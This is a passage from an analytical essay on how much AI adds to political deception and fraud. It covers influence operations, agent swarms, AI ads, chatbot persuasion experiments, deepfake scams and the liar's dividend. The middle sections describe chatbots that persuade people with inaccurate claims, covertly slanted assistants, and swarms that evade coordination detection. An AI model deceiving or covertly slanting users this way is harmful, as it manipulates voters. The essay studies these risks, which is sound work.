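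By contrast, the operators OpenAI stopped in October 2026 placed articles by their seven invented reporters in real publications. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that about a dozen outlets carried almost 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026, with more appearing after the war began. Ahmed quotes Darren Linvill, one of the researchers who studied DC Weekly, as saying the copy "looked and felt and read authentic".

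Fluent text and plausible biographies helped these operators get past editors, which gave them credibility and access to the outlets' readers. But they averaged only six or seven articles a month, in small and medium-sized outlets, and a published article may have few readers. The comparison with 2024 is also imperfect, because language models had improved and the war had increased interest in the subject.

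Russian operators have also worked hard to look credible. OpenAI found that one group ran a think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, whose employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The employees seem to have produced most of its original content themselves, although the operators had access to ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another Russian operation, which promoted a supposed community of experts called the International Burke Institute. The institute's website listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had heard of the institute, according to the think tank's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. If operators put most effort into what they lack, both cases suggest that credibility was scarcer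 than text.

### How many AI-assisted operations found an audience

Most of the operations for which OpenAI has published audience figures reached few people. OpenAI (2025) gave the Iranian operation STORM-2035 the lowest rating on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation's content spreads. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that made videos with other companies' AI tools. The figures for the Burke Institute campaign come from Bitdefender, a security company that summarised OpenAI's findings.

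| Operation | Main AI-assisted material | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian news websites, 2024 | Articles and comments | No evidence of wide sharing by real people |
| STORM-2035, 2025 | Posts on X | 150–350 views for a typical post, with no likes, shares or comments |
| Stop News, 2025 | Videos | 172 followers on X, and about 255,000 YouTube views for 50 videos |
| International Burke Institute, 2026 | Social media posts | Few views for a typical post, but 10,000–20,000 followers on some Telegram channels |
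| Invented journalists, 2026 | Articles and biographies | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets |

Stop News is the most relevant case for video generators. Its videos averaged about 5,100 views each, but OpenAI did not find that they resonated more widely. The operators had AI video but were still short of followers.

These reports cover only operations that used OpenAI's models and got caught. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that misuse of its products achieves little. A more successful operation might escape notice for longer, as DC Weekly did while its yacht story was spreading. The reports are therefore evidence that AI doesn't guarantee an audience, but weaker evidence that AI-assisted operations rarely find one.

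Losing accounts can also hold an operation back, because a large following takes longer to rebuild than a website. In 2024, OpenAI reported that repeated takedowns had reduced the social media presence of the Iranian outlet IUVM, even though it was using AI to write articles. By contrast, DC Weekly's operators quickly set up similar websites after the BBC exposed them.

### AI agents that supply their own accounts

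In most of these cases, AI helped people produce material that they then had to distribute. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) argues that AI agents could take over distribution too. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. One person could run thousands of such personas.

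The agents could map a social network to find receptive communities, then join them and win followers. They could test many versions of a message and repeat the most successful ones. They could also like one another's posts and repeat the same claim in different words, to make it look as if many independent people agreed. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions to those of their peers more than to evidence.

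This seriously challenges the argument from demand. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute demand for misinformation to people's worldviews, but a false consensus could change those worldviews by changing what people think their own side believes. Simon, Altay and Mercier also left out chatbots that befriend people before misinforming them, because in 2023 they considered this "entirely speculative".

Swarms could also weaken a defence that keeps accounts scarce. Platforms usually find coordinated networks by looking for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, but AI agents can each have their own style and posting schedule. Accounts without followers or a believable history are already cheap, and an agent could build up both over time. Schroeder and colleagues therefore see the Russian campaign of 2016 as evidence of the limits of human labour, which AI could remove.

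Suppose 1,000 agents each post once a day and get 250 views, about as many as a typical STORM-2035 post. That would be 250,000 views a day, compared with 100,000 a week for the Marren Bridge campaign. This assumes that the platform doesn't suspend the accounts and that the views come from real people. The same few thousand people could also be seeing the claim repeatedly, which might make it look more popular without spreading it further.

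Parts of such a system already exist. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. They also used invented personas to encourage an influencer who was criticising the United States. Cesarini says that start-ups such as Doublespeed offer tools that manage accounts, distribute content and simulate engagement. Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, told Xinhua that operators can keep altering a post until some versions get past moderation. Image and video generators could help by producing many variants of a clip.

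There is much less evidence that complete swarms are in use. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) concludes that the components are emerging but that nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely deployed. Schroeder and colleagues call their predictions conditional because much depends on how platforms rank and moderate posts. They also think people who suspect most strangers of being bots may turn to private groups, verified outlets and celebrities. That would make cheap accounts less useful and an established reputation more valuable.

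### Paid advertising

A political party can buy reach without running any fake accounts. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) found that at least $19.7 million had been spent on AI advertisements in the 2026 midterm campaign by late May. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) put the total at just under $80 million for 164 advertisements by early September, and the total was more than $137 million for 220 advertisements by October. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the latest figure and reports that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the advertisements.

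Most of this money paid for reach. The October total works out to about $620,000 per advertisement. If making one without AI would have cost $20,000, using AI for free would have saved only about 3% of the $620,000, too little to buy much more airtime.

AI advertisements were also a small part of campaign advertising. Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* puts spending on all political advertising at almost $3 billion by 9 August, so spending on the AI advertisements identified by early September was less than 3% of that. Without AI, sponsors would probably have spent much of the money for AI advertisements on other advertisements.

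Much of this spending did not pay for deception. The count includes anything made "at least in part" with AI (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*), so it can include an honest advertisement with a generated background. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, distinguishes cartoonish videos supporting Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, from more realistic fakes. In one realistic advertisement, the Texas Senate candidate Ken Paxton showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, making controversial remarks. Talarico had made similar remarks, but the advertisement changed some of the wording and left out context.

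Satire can look realistic too. According to PolitiFact, the group Citizens for Sanity posted six advertisements that mocked Talarico by placing a lifelike version of him in invented scenes. Some viewers may miss the joke and think the scenes happened.

Disclosure doesn't separate deceptive advertisements from harmless ones. An unlabelled cartoon may deceive nobody, and a label on Paxton's advertisement would not tell viewers which words Talarico had really said. More than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclaimer (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Ridout and Franz (2026) attribute the lack of disclosure to a patchwork of state laws in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*.

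The Wesleyan Media Project identifies AI advertisements through news reports, AI disclaimers and visible signs of AI, so it is likely to miss subtle, unlabelled fakes, which may be the most deceptive. Its total probably understates AI use, but it would greatly overstate spending on deception if we treated every AI advertisement as deceptive.

We don't yet know whether these advertisements persuaded more people than conventional ones would have. Eady and colleagues cite earlier research in which Facebook advertisements or campaign videos changed vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Walker that Paxton would probably have done better to present Talarico's real quotes without a deepfake, because voters on both sides distrust AI.

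### Who is short of reach

Reach most clearly limits covert networks that have failed to build an audience, such as STORM-2035 and Stop News. They can already produce more content than people will look at, so a better video generator would add little unless its clips were good enough for strangers to share. Credibility is the greater limit for operators who try to place stories in real outlets. Language models have eased that constraint, but they can't give an invented expert a real reputation.

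Well-funded parties can buy reach for deceptive material. Cesarini reports that disinformation campaigns around the European elections of spring 2026 used covert political advertisements on Meta's platforms and TikTok. State broadcasters and popular influencers already have large audiences, so they stand to gain more from convincing synthetic media than obscure networks do. That would change if AI agents made believable accounts cheap.

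## Persuasion by AI text and conversation

A deceiver can also do without pictures and use a language model to argue with people by text, in thousands of one-on-one conversations at once. The Marren Bridge campaign could use one to message residents, ask what they had heard about the attack and answer each doubt with another supposed fact. Old footage can't replace these conversations because it can't respond to what a viewer says. The nearest substitute is a human canvasser, whose time costs far more than the roughly five cents of computing that Chen and colleagues paid for each chatbot conversation.

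### How much conversations change minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections, and persuaded voters more than video advertisements usually do.

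*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared chatbots with human persuaders and questioned the participants again months later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would sign a real petition with their name and email address.

| Experiment | People | Comparison | Immediate effect | Later effect |
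|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, US experiment | Over 2,300 | Random assignment to either candidate's chatbot | 3.9 points towards Harris among likely Trump voters, 2.3 towards Trump among likely Harris voters | About a third after more than a month |
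| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | 5,198 | Unrelated video | About 13% more people in favour | About 5% after five weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, human persuaders | 2,782 who answered again | Chat about a neutral topic | 12.9 points for AI, 7.3 for humans | 1.9 and 0.4 points after 5–10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, petitions | 14,779 | Chat about a neutral topic | 12.8% and 19.7% more people signed, in two studies | |

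The percentages for immediate effects are shares of people (in percentage points), while the "points" are average movements on a scale from 0 to 100, so a ten-point movement doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. The experiments mostly concerned opinions about policies and candidates rather than false claims about events. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which chatbots persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, and other research in which chatbots talked people out of them.

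Whether a chatbot persuades better than alternatives such as advertising or video seems to depend on how much it writes. According to Science in Poland, the effects Lin and colleagues found in the United States were about four times those of advertising in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Chen and colleagues found their chatbots no better than a video of a person making the case, but they had told the chatbots to keep each reply under 60 words, and a typical chatbot wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation.

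In the 2026 comparison with humans, the chatbots averaged 294 words per reply. They beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite debaters by 4.6 points. The debaters, who included four world champions, had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. When the researchers held the chatbots to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the chatbots no longer had an advantage over debaters who had since been coached.

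### Personal profiles and factual claims

Two 2025 studies give little support to the fear that AI will persuade people by using what it knows about them to pick the argument that will work. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models each participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on details such as age and party as well. This personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average, and no version added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

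The best-known evidence for tailoring is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), that study found that GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. But the comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it can't show how much the information helped. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of two studies, and appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse than generic ones in both.

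A chatbot with no profile of the person it is talking to can still respond to them individually, because people tell it their objections as they talk. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction, but Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were larger and are better evidence.

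Making many factual-sounding claims increased persuasion much more than using a profile did. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models told to give facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary, reports that Lin and colleagues' chatbots became substantially less persuasive when told not to use facts.

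The more persuasive models were also less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of all claims were rated accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o, the instruction to use facts cut the share from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of under six claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

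The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Still, a deceiver only needs false claims to work as well as true ones. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal persuasion, and people's suspicion that their partner had made things up barely correlated with how much of what it wrote was false (0.05).

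Facts were less useful for getting people to act. In the second petition study, presenting facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, the least of the eight strategies, while combining all the techniques raised it by 23.7. Signing rose mostly among people who already supported the cause. A campaign that wants its supporters to donate or turn out may therefore gain from chatbots without changing anyone's mind.

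Access to the newest models is not essential either. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model that can run on a laptop and added a second model, trained on past conversations, to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### A million text messages

Participants in these experiments were paid to talk, whereas a campaign has to persuade strangers to reply, stay in the conversation and trust whoever is writing. American campaigns tried this in 2026. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes a chatbot that supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Its backers texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters, and just over 10,000 (0.9%) replied.

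Another company, Vector Political, gave higher figures in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. It said that 5% to 10% of people reply, and that 10% to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. It also reported 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, about 1%, which fits those rates if it counted only the longer exchanges as conversations.

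Suppose a campaign texts a million people, 5% reply, and 15% of those stay for a full conversation. If the chatbot changes the minds of 5% of the people who stay, as Chen and colleagues found after five weeks, then:

people moved = 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 375

| Assumption | Reply | Stay | Lasting effect | People moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 15% | 5% | 375 |
| Wisconsin's reply rate | 0.9% | 15% | 5% | about 70 |
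| Vector Political's highest rates | 10% | 20% | 5% | 1,000 |
| A chatbot 1.7 times as persuasive | 5% | 15% | 8.5% | about 640 |
| No fading after the conversation | 5% | 15% | 13% | 975 |
| Everyone replies and stays | 100% | 100% | 5% | 50,000 |

The 1.7 figure comes from the 2025 experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much their most persuasive combination would improve on the average one. Uptake has far more room to grow than persuasiveness, because in the starting case more than 99% of the people contacted never have a full conversation. Tappin (2025) makes the same argument about digital content in general in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average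 ones.

The starting case may be optimistic because it assumes that people who reply to a political text are as persuadable as paid participants. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Meta advertisements were less willing to engage than the study's survey participants. An advertisement that offered no payment reached 14,523 accounts, but only 55 people wrote anything to the chatbot. Offering a dollar helped, but the user wrote nothing in 59% of the resulting conversations.

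Ordinary advertising looks competitive by comparison. Chen and colleagues assumed that only 1% of the effect of video advertisements in their experiment would carry over to real life, the lowest estimate from 12 experts. A million views would then persuade 500 people, or 7,000 at the experts' median estimate of 14%.

On these assumptions, the Wisconsin campaign can't have gained much from its chatbot. If all 10,000 people who replied had stayed in the conversation, and the chatbot had persuaded 13% of them just before the vote, Taylor would have gained about 1,300 votes in a race she won easily.

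Distrust of AI seems to matter less once people are talking. Chen and colleagues' chatbot was about equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a teacher called Nicole. Distrust may matter more before the conversation starts. A woman in Cleveland who gets up to five political texts a day told NPR that she has no idea who is on the other end. AI agents that join existing online discussions could avoid inviting people to talk, but they would need believable accounts.

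### Control of a popular assistant

An important objection to this calculation is that many people already talk to chatbots without a campaign inviting them to. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that about half of American adults use them. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10% to 15% of Americans used chatbots to learn about elections. Whoever controls a popular assistant does not need to get people to start talking to it.

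Out of one million Americans, 100,000 to 150,000 would ask chatbots about elections. If every assistant they used were slanted and this changed the minds of 5% of them, that would be 5,000 to 7,500 people, 13 to 20 times as many as the text campaign would persuade. A single company that slanted its assistants would reach only its share of these users.

The 5% figure, however, comes from chatbots that argued openly for a position. An owner who wanted to hide the slant would have to be more subtle. If a hidden slant had only a tenth of the effect, it would move 500 to 750 people per million, or 130,000 to 195,000 of the roughly 260 million American adults, which is still enough to decide a close election. The effect of each conversation would fade, but people return to their assistants, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

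David Rand, one of Lin's co-authors, told Futurism that AI companies could meaningfully change people's minds if they made their models favour one side. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that companies could influence political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect lasting changes in public opinion to remain difficult to achieve, but they also worry that governments could use their control over AI development to build favoured narratives into the technology.

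The objection is therefore right about a few companies and governments, but most deception campaigns don't control an assistant. Those that do would risk exposure, because anyone can put the same question to several assistants and compare the answers, though a slant that varied from user to user would be harder to find. These experiments and estimates show what an assistant's owner could do, but they aren't evidence that any owner has done it. The chatbot mistakes about voting that McQue describes can also mislead people, but they aren't deception campaigns.

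### What picture counts miss

A private text conversation would not appear in CONVEX or any other count of false pictures. The share of false pictures made with AI is therefore almost no evidence of whether chatbots are misleading millions of people or almost nobody.

Better image and video generators would not change the result of the example text campaign, but a higher reply rate or growing reliance on assistants could change it a lot. The argument from cheapfakes may hold for generators, but it can't establish that AI as a whole adds little to deception. A campaign could measure its chatbot's effect by texting a random half of its list and surveying both halves later. The most useful evidence about assistants would come from regular tests of how they answer political questions for different kinds of users.

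## Deceptions that depend on a fabricated face or voice

Some frauds and political forgeries, like the transport minister's confirmation in the Marren Bridge story, cannot rely on old footage because the target expects a particular person to be saying particular words now.

If any one of these expectations is missing, the campaign can usually find a substitute. If the audience would accept any official, the campaign could hire an actor. If the minister only had to look worried, footage of an old press conference with a new caption would be enough. If the audience could wait a week, an impersonator or an editor would have time to produce a convincing fake.

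In March 2022, a deepfake of President Zelensky met all three conditions. *Face Deepfakes* (2025), a review of the technology, reports that he appeared to tell Ukrainians to stop fighting and surrender their weapons, and that hackers got the video onto the television channel Ukraine 24. Real footage could not have replaced the deepfake, because no archive contained such an order. The deepfake still failed. It was crude, and Zelensky rejected it in his own video the same day.

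Even a live video impersonation doesn't always require AI-generated video. In June 2022, the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna each took a video call from someone they believed was Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Vienna's mayor noticed nothing wrong during the call. The German television programme Kontraste traced the footage to a real interview with Klitschko, which the hoaxers had apparently cut up and replayed to fit the conversation.

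### Impersonation fraud

The best-known corporate case dates from early 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video conference in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues were all deepfakes. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, or about US$25.6 million. Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had made the fakes in advance from public recordings, and that the figures on screen mostly gave orders.

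This case is unusually good evidence that synthetic media mattered, because the fraudsters had already tried text and the employee had doubted it. But fraudsters have stolen more with text alone: between 2013 and 2015, a Lithuanian man took more than $120 million from Google and Facebook with emails and forged invoices from a supposed supplier.

The newest official figures, from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), suggest that most fraud still works without a fabricated face or voice. The report covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In business email compromise, fraudsters take over or imitate a company's communications to redirect payments.

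| Type of fraud | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and family emergencies | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
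| All internet crime | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The FBI's $893 million figure covers losses from any complaint that refers to AI, not just those involving synthetic media. It includes scams that used a chatbot to write messages, and would also include money that a victim put into a fake "AI trading" scheme. The report specifically links just over $5 million in losses to cloned voices, all from calls that imitated a relative in distress. Some of these victims might have paid without the clone, since fraudsters were posing as grandchildren in trouble before voice cloning existed.

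However, the FBI points out that many victims don't realise AI was involved. If victims of business email compromise noticed AI in only one case in ten, the true share of losses involving AI would be about 10% rather than 1%. The other 90% would still come from methods that need no AI, and some of the 10% would involve only AI-written emails.

Large individual losses also make the figures unstable. Only 135 complaints about business email compromise mentioned AI, and one more loss the size of Arup's would have almost doubled their total. Their average loss was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for all business email compromise complaints. Fraudsters may save AI for bigger targets, or a few large cases may have raised the average. The FBI did not record AI as a separate category in its 2023 and 2024 figures, so no trend is available.

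Cryptocurrency investment fraud caused the largest losses, at $7.2 billion. Fraudsters typically make contact by text message, social media, advertisements or dating apps, then spend a long time winning the victim's trust. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia force trafficked people to do much of this work. Language models could replace that labour, but better video would help mainly when a victim asks to see the person they have been writing to.

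Reported losses are also an incomplete measure of the harm. Losses from employment fraud came to almost $13 million in complaints that mentioned AI. The FBI describes applicants who use voice spoofing, and possibly deepfakes, in online job interviews. These applicants generally seem to want access to a company's private network, and the harm from that access may never appear in a complaint.

### A forged recording before the Slovak election

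On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a fake recording appeared of a conversation about rigging the vote between the liberal leader Michal Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová. Exit polls put Šimečka's party ahead, but it lost to Smer, Robert Fico's pro-Russian party. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) stated that the fake had swung the election.

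*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reconstructs how the deepfake spread. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwarded it at 12:05 p.m. on Telegram, where about 13,000 people viewed it. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it around 3 p.m. on Facebook, where it drew about 50,000 more views. The police published a warning about an hour later, and the news agency AFP published a fact check shortly before 10 p.m. An AFP fact-checker put the total at more than 100,000 views.

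The recording therefore circulated for about ten hours before the fact check, not two days. But Slovak law barred the media from discussing election developments in the last days before the vote, and a correction doesn't reach or convince everyone. Tódová told The Times (*Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?*, 2023) that her friends and readers knew the recording was fake, while people who voted for Smer thought it was real.

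The size of Fico's victory makes it unlikely that the recording decided the election. Smer won 23% to 18%, a lead of about 150,000 votes out of roughly three million. Each voter who switches between the two parties changes the gap by two, so the recording would have had to move about 75,000 people from Šimečka's party to Smer. That is three in four listeners if 100,000 people heard it, or one in four if 300,000 did. One analyst told The Times that hundreds of thousands heard it. Even one in four is about twice the share of paid participants that Chen and colleagues' chatbots won over.

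Many listeners would also not have voted for Šimečka anyway. The same analyst found that the recording spread particularly in Telegram channels that usually supported Fico. Tomáš Valášek, the vice-president of Šimečka's party, told The Times that the party had done better than its rival among undecided voters in the last days. He thought the exit polls were wrong because many Fico voters distrusted pollsters and refused to talk to them. His account is more credible because it runs against a losing party's motive to blame a forgery.

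The recording could instead have brought Fico's supporters out to vote, as a Slovak fact-checker suggested at the time. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that it played a key role in mobilising them, but calls its own analysis speculative for lack of data. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, call it reductive to say that deepfakes swung the election. Before the vote, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. These people already suspected what the recording appeared to show. None of this work measured the recording's effect on votes. Even a shift too small to change the winner could have influenced coalition talks among the seven parties that won seats.

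Two good impersonators might have been able to fake the recording, but old footage could not have replaced it. The sound was so poor that the video had subtitles, and a data analyst who examined it could not tell exactly how the forgers had made it. Listeners expect a secret recording to sound bad, so a generator doesn't have to be as good to fake one as it would to fake a television interview.

People can also reject or accept a forged recording for reasons unrelated to its quality. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined 106 of the most-liked comments on a March 2024 post from the civil war in Sudan, which carried a fabricated conversation in which the army's leader, General al-Burhan, ordered attacks on civilians. About 82% of the comments expressed distrust and 9% trust, but only a tenth of the reasons for distrust concerned AI. Some commenters accepted the recording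 as real and defended what the general seemed to say. Popular comments are a poor sample of listeners, but these suggest that a better voice clone would have changed few of the objections.

Forgeries that look like ordinary news evidence may have more potential. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025), a study of synthetic images on social media, found that most deepfakes reached small audiences. Highly realistic fabrications were rare but drew more engagement than most other political categories. The study concludes that the threat comes from targeted, credible fabrications rather than from large numbers of deepfakes.

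### Fabricated evidence for a few officials

Some forgeries need no public audience. Suppose someone who wants the transport minister dismissed sends the prime minister's office a fake recording of him offering to sell the plans of a bridge to the enemy. Three or four people hear it. If they believe it, the minister loses his job, and if they don't, they may keep the attempt secret. Neither outcome would appear in CONVEX or a fact-check survey.

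There is very little public evidence about this danger, and most of it concerns impersonation rather than forged evidence. In September 2024, the American senator Ben Cardin joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin became suspicious when the caller pressed him with politically charged questions, and he ended the call. The FBI warned in May and again in December 2025 about messages impersonating senior American officials. In one case in the summer of 2025, someone imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing in messages to three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress.

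These cases show that people are attempting this kind of deception. But we know about them because somebody saw through them, so we can't use them to estimate how often it succeeds.

Forgers have also reached officials without AI. In 2002, American intelligence obtained forged documents about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The International Atomic Energy Agency exposed them in March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion. A recording might persuade officials more quickly than a document, but they can also consult forensic experts and secret sources that an ordinary voter lacks. Without documented cases of synthetic evidence changing a decision, there is no sound basis for estimating how much improved generators would help forgers.

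### Real recordings dismissed as fake

The liar's dividend can work without any fabrication as long as the audience knows that fabrications are possible. In Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped prompt a failed coup, according to *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024).

Their five experiments tested whether such allegations help a politician. More than 15,000 Americans read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response, while others saw an invented statement in which the politician claimed the story was false. One version of the statement stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally.

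After participants read a written report, the two versions raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the share of participants who would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even people from the opposing party became somewhat more favourable.

When the politician responded to a video, three of four tests found no significant gain in support. The exception was the statement that blamed opponents, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022 but not significantly in February 2021. Over that period, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. Growing awareness could explain the change, but so could the recent elections or differences between the two samples. The wording of the responses to video and text also differed. After a video, the politician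 alleged that someone had made a deepfake, which may be harder to believe than a plain denial of a written story.

These results complicate the usual fear about synthetic media generators, because the dividend was largest for text, which anyone could already invent in 2021. In another of the experiments, politicians who called a written report misinformation did better than those who apologised, but not significantly better than those who simply denied the story. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from denial itself, which politicians used long before deepfakes. The misinformation claims also did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence.

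However, all five experiments took place before convincing video generators were widely available, and a case from Sudan suggests why that matters. In July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed an authentic recording of himself as AI-generated. Mohamed found that about 91% of 105 popular replies expressed distrust of his claim and 2% accepted it. The most common reason given was that AI couldn't have produced the recording's local slang and overlapping voices. That argument was reasonable in 2023, but it gets weaker as generators improve. Better generators could therefore increase the liar's dividend even if nobody used them to deceive.

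People can also use doubt about real footage to support a false story. In March 2026, during the war in Iran, rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. Videos showed him alive, but many people shared them with the claim that they were AI-generated. EDMO calls this "reverse disinformation" and lists it among the four most widely circulated false stories in the EU that month. We don't know how many viewers believed the rumour, but the case is strong evidence that doubt about authentic video can spread widely.

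The case also exposes a weakness in premise 1. The Netanyahu footage was authentic but people misrepresented it, so by the usual definition it was miscaptioned media. Someone counting cases could include it as evidence that deceivers don't need AI, even though the deception depended on viewers knowing what AI can do. Nate Persily of Stanford told Walker that he worries more about such dismissals of real material than about people being duped by AI-made media.

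### Who, for how long, and with what substitute?

An analyst can judge whether a new deception depends on a generator by considering who must be fooled, for how long, and what the deceiver could use instead of a synthetic face or voice. Reach matters less when there are fewer people to fool, and a fake that only has to work briefly faces less scrutiny. How much the generator adds then depends on the available substitute.

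| Deception | Who must be fooled | For how long | Best substitute for synthetic media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footage of a bombed bridge | Many strangers | Until attention moves on | An old clip, often about as good |
| The Arup video conference | One employee | Until the money is out of reach | Emails, which the employee had distrusted |
| A call from a relative in distress | One parent or grandparent | Minutes or hours | A crying stranger on a bad line |
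| The Slovak recording | Many voters | Two days | Two impersonators |
| A recording that incriminates a minister | A few officials and their experts | Until they decide, and perhaps longer | Forged documents or an impersonator |

Suppose a caller who sounds like the transport minister orders the engineer on duty to close the Marren Bridge. The caller has to fool only the engineer, and just until the traffic stops. A fake email would be enough if the engineer normally takes orders by email, and a human impersonator might be enough if the engineer has never spoken to the minister. If they speak every week, the caller needs a very good voice clone that can answer questions, so the quality of the generator could determine whether the deception works. If the engineer has to call the minister back on a known number before acting, even a perfect clone will probably fail.

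## Forecasting the added harm of better generators

Premise 4 of the argument from cheapfakes is that better generators add little harm. To test it, we have to estimate marginal harm by comparing the actual world with one that lacks the better generator, and nobody can observe that second world.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed a framework for such comparisons. They wanted to know how much risk comes from open models, whose weights anyone can download, beyond the risk from closed models and older technology. The same six steps work for a new video generator:

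1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the existing risk without the generator.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what the generator adds.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

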